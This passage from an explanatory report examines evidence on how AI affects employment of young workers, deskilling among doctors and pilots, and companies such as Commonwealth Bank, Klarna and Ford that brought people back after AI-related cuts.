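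Earlier over-hiring is another possible explanation. During the pandemic, employment held up much better in exposed occupations than in others, because office staff could work from home while restaurants closed. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the rest. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, relative employment should have stopped falling when it returned to its earlier level. It reached that level in late 2022 and then fell by about another 17 points. The gap also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring was best known.

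Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms with many remote staff may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to their payroll data and still found a link, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

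Controlling for education weakens the result most, reducing the estimate from 18 points to 9. No more than 35% of workers have degrees in any of the occupations least exposed to AI, so it is difficult to compare exposed and unexposed jobs that need similar schooling. Pandemic disruption may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would hurt graduate jobs with or without AI. But AI may also be best at the work graduates learn to do, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

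A general slowdown in hiring could widen the gap by itself, because it also hits people who don't yet have a job, and exposed occupations take more of their recruits straight from university. The researchers reply that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

The most serious doubt is how well the payroll records represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but only about two points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The plausible range for the government figure runs from a 5.5-point disadvantage for young workers in exposed jobs to a 1.1-point advantage. The payroll sample has too many large firms and leaves out new ones because it follows the same firms throughout. Young people may have found similar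 work at small companies.

Estimates have also changed between versions of the study. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a relative decline of 16% in November of that year, after adjusting for events that affected whole firms. The 19% comes from a simpler calculation without that adjustment. Calculated the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in 11 months.

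"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" presents its results as an early warning and does not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Young workers at these firms clearly did worse in exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible reason for part of the gap. But the national effect could be anywhere from nearly nothing to most of what the payroll records show.

### Unemployment among graduates

If AI had closed off many entry-level jobs, one might expect unemployment among new graduates to rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in official survey data from June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was seeking work. They found that new graduates' unemployment was not unusually high for summer and had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

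Some people give up searching and drop out of the official unemployment rate. Including everyone who said they wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment, but this broader rate still showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher unemployment in 2026 in occupations that allow remote work.

These results are compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to become a junior analyst but works in a café counts as employed, even though an occupation exposed to AI has one fewer worker. Unemployment figures can show that AI has not left large numbers of graduates without any work, but not whether graduates are in the jobs they trained for.

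### Why employers' reasons can mislead

Employers know things about their decisions that payroll records don't contain, such as why they bought machines or cut jobs. The reasons they gave in the cases described earlier varied. Japanese nursing homes were struggling to keep staff, health services wanted to screen more people with the radiologists they had, and McClatchy said its old business model no longer worked.

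Such explanations may be sincere but wrong, and employers often have a motive to choose one over another. Suppose a company loses a big customer and dismisses 100 of its 1,000 office staff. Investors will expect lower profits if executives blame the lost customer, but may expect the same sales at lower cost if executives say AI has made the staff unnecessary. Blaming AI can therefore make layoffs look better to investors, even at a company that hardly uses it.

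Other employers have reasons to understate AI's role. A newspaper gains little by announcing that software has replaced reporters if its union contract requires notice of new technology and its readers distrust machine-written news. Managers who have bought a machine may also overrate it, as the Japanese surveys on monitoring robots suggest.

An outsider can test a firm's claim that AI replaced workers by checking whether the software was in regular use before the cuts, whether the firm still produces as much of what the dismissed staff produced, and whether it hired contractors to do the same work. If competitors without AI made similar cuts, falling demand is a better explanation.

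Even these checks can miss one way AI affects jobs. A firm may stop hiring because its managers expect AI to do the work next year. AI has then reduced hiring without taking over any tasks, and if the managers are wrong, the work may go undone.

Workers can also say why they lost a job. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from the polling firm YouGov in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Given the sample size, the share of all American workers who would report losing a job to AI is probably between 2% and 4%.

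Workers often know only what their employer told them, so their survey answers can repeat the same excuses. The survey also covers job loss, whereas the payroll study found that the change came mostly through hiring. People who were never hired have no job loss to report and usually can't know whether AI was the reason. Any employer survey limited to layoffs also misses changes in hiring.

### What headcounts miss

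AI has made it harder to tell from job advertisements which posts employers no longer fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton, which found that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Advertised vacancies could then rise while hiring falls.

Official headcounts by occupation also combine beginners with veterans. If a newsroom of 40 stops recruiting trainees and keeps everyone else, it still has nearly 40 journalists a year later. The payroll study could detect such a change only because its data included each worker's age.

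Headcounts also don't measure how people spend their time. The US survey counts part-time and full-time employees the same way, and a teacher who no longer writes lesson plans still counts as one teacher. Employment statistics would not have shown the fall in mammogram readings by radiologists in the MASAI trial either.

Authority is even harder to observe. Hospitals could check how long each radiologist had a scan open before signing the report, to find out whether radiologists still judge the scans themselves.

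## What happens to human skill, and when people are brought back

Whether people can take work back from machines depends partly on whether they can still do it. Researchers have measured how well people in medicine and aviation work without their machines. Several companies that cut staff because of AI have since hired people again.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now draw a box around anything suspicious in the video during the procedure.

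In 2025, Budzyń and co-authors reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that doctors at four Polish centres found fewer adenomas without the software after they had started using it. They looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648). That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 procedures, with a plausible range of 16 to 105, based on figures in *Augmentation or erosion?*

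A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as younger patients, who have fewer adenomas, or tired or hurried doctors, who may miss more. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for several such differences. According to *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, the differences between the two periods should, if anything, have led to more detections in the later one. But the study covered only one AI system and three months in each period, and all the doctors were very experienced.

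A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more. The table shows how often they found polyps, a broader category of growth, that were at least 5 mm across.

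| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using the software than before it started. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but almost none of that gain remained afterwards once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

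Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, so any loss might disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because the plausible range for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The software also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

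A three-year study by Okumura and co-authors also found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. A companion editorial in *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve with experience over three years, and that could hide a loss caused by AI. The Polish result is therefore a plausible warning that later studies have not confirmed.

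### Decay, missed learning and lapses of attention

Deskilling can mean that people lose a skill they once had or that beginners never acquire it. People who have the skill may also stop paying attention when their only job is to check a machine.

Aviation has the longest record of how skills decay, because airline pilots have worked with autopilots for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and co-authors had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

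Parts of a skill may decay at different rates. A reporter who has edited AI drafts for years might still write clear sentences but find it harder to decide what the story is.

Beginners who always work with AI may never learn to work without it. Some researchers call this "never-skilling". The clearest experimental example is the Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot and then did worse in the exam. The less experienced doctors in Norway also found more polyps with the software, but did not become measurably better at finding them alone.

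Some beginners may not get the chance to practise at all. *The AI hiring paradox*, an article by the staffing firm Robert Half, reports that 35% of hiring managers now put more emphasis on experienced candidates than on beginners. It adds that AI is taking over data entry, basic analysis and other tasks that beginners used to train on. This and the payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25 are evidence that beginners have fewer opportunities to learn. It will take years to find out whether tomorrow's professionals will be less skilled.

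Automation bias, a lapse of attention in which people accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, can start on the first day of use. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and co-authors asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 45%. The radiologists' skills had no time to decay during the experiment, so the wrong suggestions must have misled them.

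People can also trust a machine too little, as the Kenyan clinicians did when they ignored good advice. An employer can find out what is wrong by switching the machine off. A worker who only relied on it too much should recover at once, one whose skill has decayed will need practice, and one who never learned the task will need training.

The doctors in Poland found fewer adenomas even with the software off, possibly because using it had changed their habits. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for a box might search less thoroughly even when no box will appear. This would fit both the fall in Poland and the lack of a lasting fall in Norway.

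Inattention may also make skills decay faster. In the simulator study, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at the thinking tasks.

### Companies that went back to people

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI "voice bot" was reducing the number of calls, but it reversed the decision within weeks. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

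The bank apologised in August after a dispute before Australia's workplace tribunal. It told Information Age that it had made an "error" and did need the roles. The employees could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with redundancy pay.

The bank restored the same posts, but they made up less than 2% of its roughly 2,400 contact centre jobs. The union counts more than 1,000 further cuts in 2026, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), while the bank says over 500 of the people affected have moved to other roles. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that Australia's four biggest banks have cut or plan to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025. Some of that work has gone overseas, so not all of the cuts are due to AI.

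Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed its shift to automated customer service less than its publicity suggested. In early 2024 it introduced a customer service chatbot that it said did the work of 700 agents, and it stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

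The new jobs were different from the old ones. CX Dive reports that Klarna recruits agents from among its customers, who log in remotely for extra money, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped that these recruits would eventually replace a few thousand agents who worked for outside contractors. He also said that the agents the chatbot replaced all kept their jobs because their employers moved them to other clients, but Klarna is the only source for this claim.

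Klarna's chatbot meanwhile took on more work. The company said that by late 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 because it did not replace people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that about 20% of employees leave each year, so Klarna could get there in two years without dismissing anyone if it stopped hiring.

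After years of automating its quality checks, Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI tools had not worked as well as expected (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). Some were former employees, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026). That same month, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. Ford still uses AI alongside the engineers, and a spokesperson credited both for the result.

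### How common reversals are

News stories are a poor guide to how often companies bring people back. Reporters are more likely to cover a company that admits a mistake about AI than one that stops replacing people who leave. News coverage can also miss reversals. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells recruitment tests, told Bussewitz that employers may reverse cuts quietly because shareholders had liked the cuts.

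Staff records avoid some of these problems. The software company Visier analysed records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off workers had returned, according to Digital Watch's *Companies call back workers as AI fails to replace jobs*. The figure covers layoffs for any reason and misses posts that employers filled with someone else.

Surveys of managers give much higher figures because they ask about posts. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* cites a Robert Half survey in which 34% of Canadian employers that had cut jobs when they first adopted AI had restored the same or similar posts. But AI had not necessarily failed in all these cases. In Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, 38% of managers said AI had needed more human oversight than expected, and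 38% said business had grown.

A poll by the outplacement firm Careerminds suggests that many reversals are quick. People Matters reports that 17.8% of human resources leaders had rehired for roles they had cut within three months and another 52.1% within six, while only 2.1% had waited more than a year. But the poll covered only leaders who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, according to Innovative Human Capital, so it could hardly have found slow reversals. Nearly a third said that rehiring had cost more than the layoffs had saved, The HR Digest reports.

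In an SHL survey of 2,036 workers in the United States and Britain, nearly one in five of the Americans said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had then asked them back, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). This widely reported figure is probably too high, because only about 3% of American workers in the YouGov survey described earlier said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Some of SHL's respondents may have counted the loss of a few tasks as being replaced.

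Companies seem to hand work to AI more often without layoffs than with them, at least in customer service. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders, the research firm Gartner (2025) found that 20% had reduced staffing because of AI, while 55% had kept it stable and were serving more customers. In a later survey, 31% had made or planned AI-related layoffs of frontline staff, but Gartner also reports that 63% were shrinking frontline staff gradually by not replacing people who left. These changes involve no dismissals that rehiring could undo, so they don't appear in counts of reversals.

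Many expected job cuts also do not happen, so there are fewer to reverse. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later.

### When going back is easier

Bringing people back should be easier soon after a handover, while skilled workers are still available, and when customers notice that the service has worsened. The three companies only partly fit this pattern.

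| Company | Time until the change | Where the people came from | How problems showed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | About a month | Still employed | More calls, overtime |
| Klarna | Just over a year | New remote workers | Poorer service |
| Ford | Years | Former, new and promoted staff | Faults in cars |

Ford's case shows that a company can bring people back some time after a handover if experienced workers are still available. Ford had a strong reason to look for them, because a carmaker pays for many of its own mistakes through repairs and recalls. Experience matters less at a call centre, where a new agent can learn the job fairly quickly. Hospitals would find it much harder to replace radiologists after a similar delay.

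Commonwealth Bank's employees could also see that calls were rising, and their union could challenge the bank's explanation. Nursing-home residents and patients whose cancer the software missed often lack comparable evidence or an organisation to represent them. Reopening the New York trading floor was even easier because the exchange had closed it only temporarily.

These cases can't show which condition matters most, because all of them ended in some return to people. A proper test would include companies that had similar problems but kept the machines. The switching-cost model predicts that many companies would keep them.

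The cost of rehiring also gives employers a reason to fill restored posts more cheaply. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to reverse half of AI layoffs, often by hiring overseas or at lower pay. Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, under different job titles. In SHL's survey, though, 51% of the former employees asked back wanted a substantial raise, and 42% wanted assurances about job security.

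### Remedies for lost skill

The most common recommendation is regular practice without AI. The Decoder reports that experts who commented on the Polish study called for it. In 2013, the US aviation regulator similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors. Judging by Casner and co-authors' results, pilots would also need to practise navigating and spotting failures without automation.

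The Polish study suggests that occasional practice may not be enough. In the three months after the software arrived, the 19 doctors averaged about 34 colonoscopies each without it, and they still found fewer adenomas than before. If AI caused the decline, treating some patients without AI did not prevent it. Longer periods without AI may work better, as the Norwegian results hint, and a trial could compare them with occasional practice.

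Doctors who practise on patients without the software could also miss polyps. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more of every 100 procedures with the software than before they had it. Practising on recorded videos would avoid that risk, just as simulators let pilots practise emergencies without endangering passengers.

Protected training posts are meant to keep a supply of people who could take the work back. According to Illingworth, IBM is tripling its graduate hiring even though its human resources software answers 94% of employees' queries. That shows an employer can combine automation with recruitment, but it is too early to know what the graduates will learn. A post won't help much if the trainee only approves AI's answers. Giving trainees hints instead of answers, as in the Turkish experiment, might at least avoid harm.

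Employers may also rely on one another to pay for training. A professional body could spread the cost more evenly by requiring a minimum amount of unassisted work before anyone qualifies. This requirement would not by itself create training posts, so the profession might also need public money for training.

The mammography experiment is strong evidence that requiring human sign-off doesn't guarantee an independent check. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, but this would take nearly as long as doing the work themselves.

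An easier approach is to test reviewers with cases whose answers are already known. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. A hospital could add old scans with confirmed cancers, labelled as normal, to the batches that radiologists approve. If they approved most of those scans, the hospital would know that radiologists were approving scans without properly checking them, without having to wait years for missed cancers to appear.
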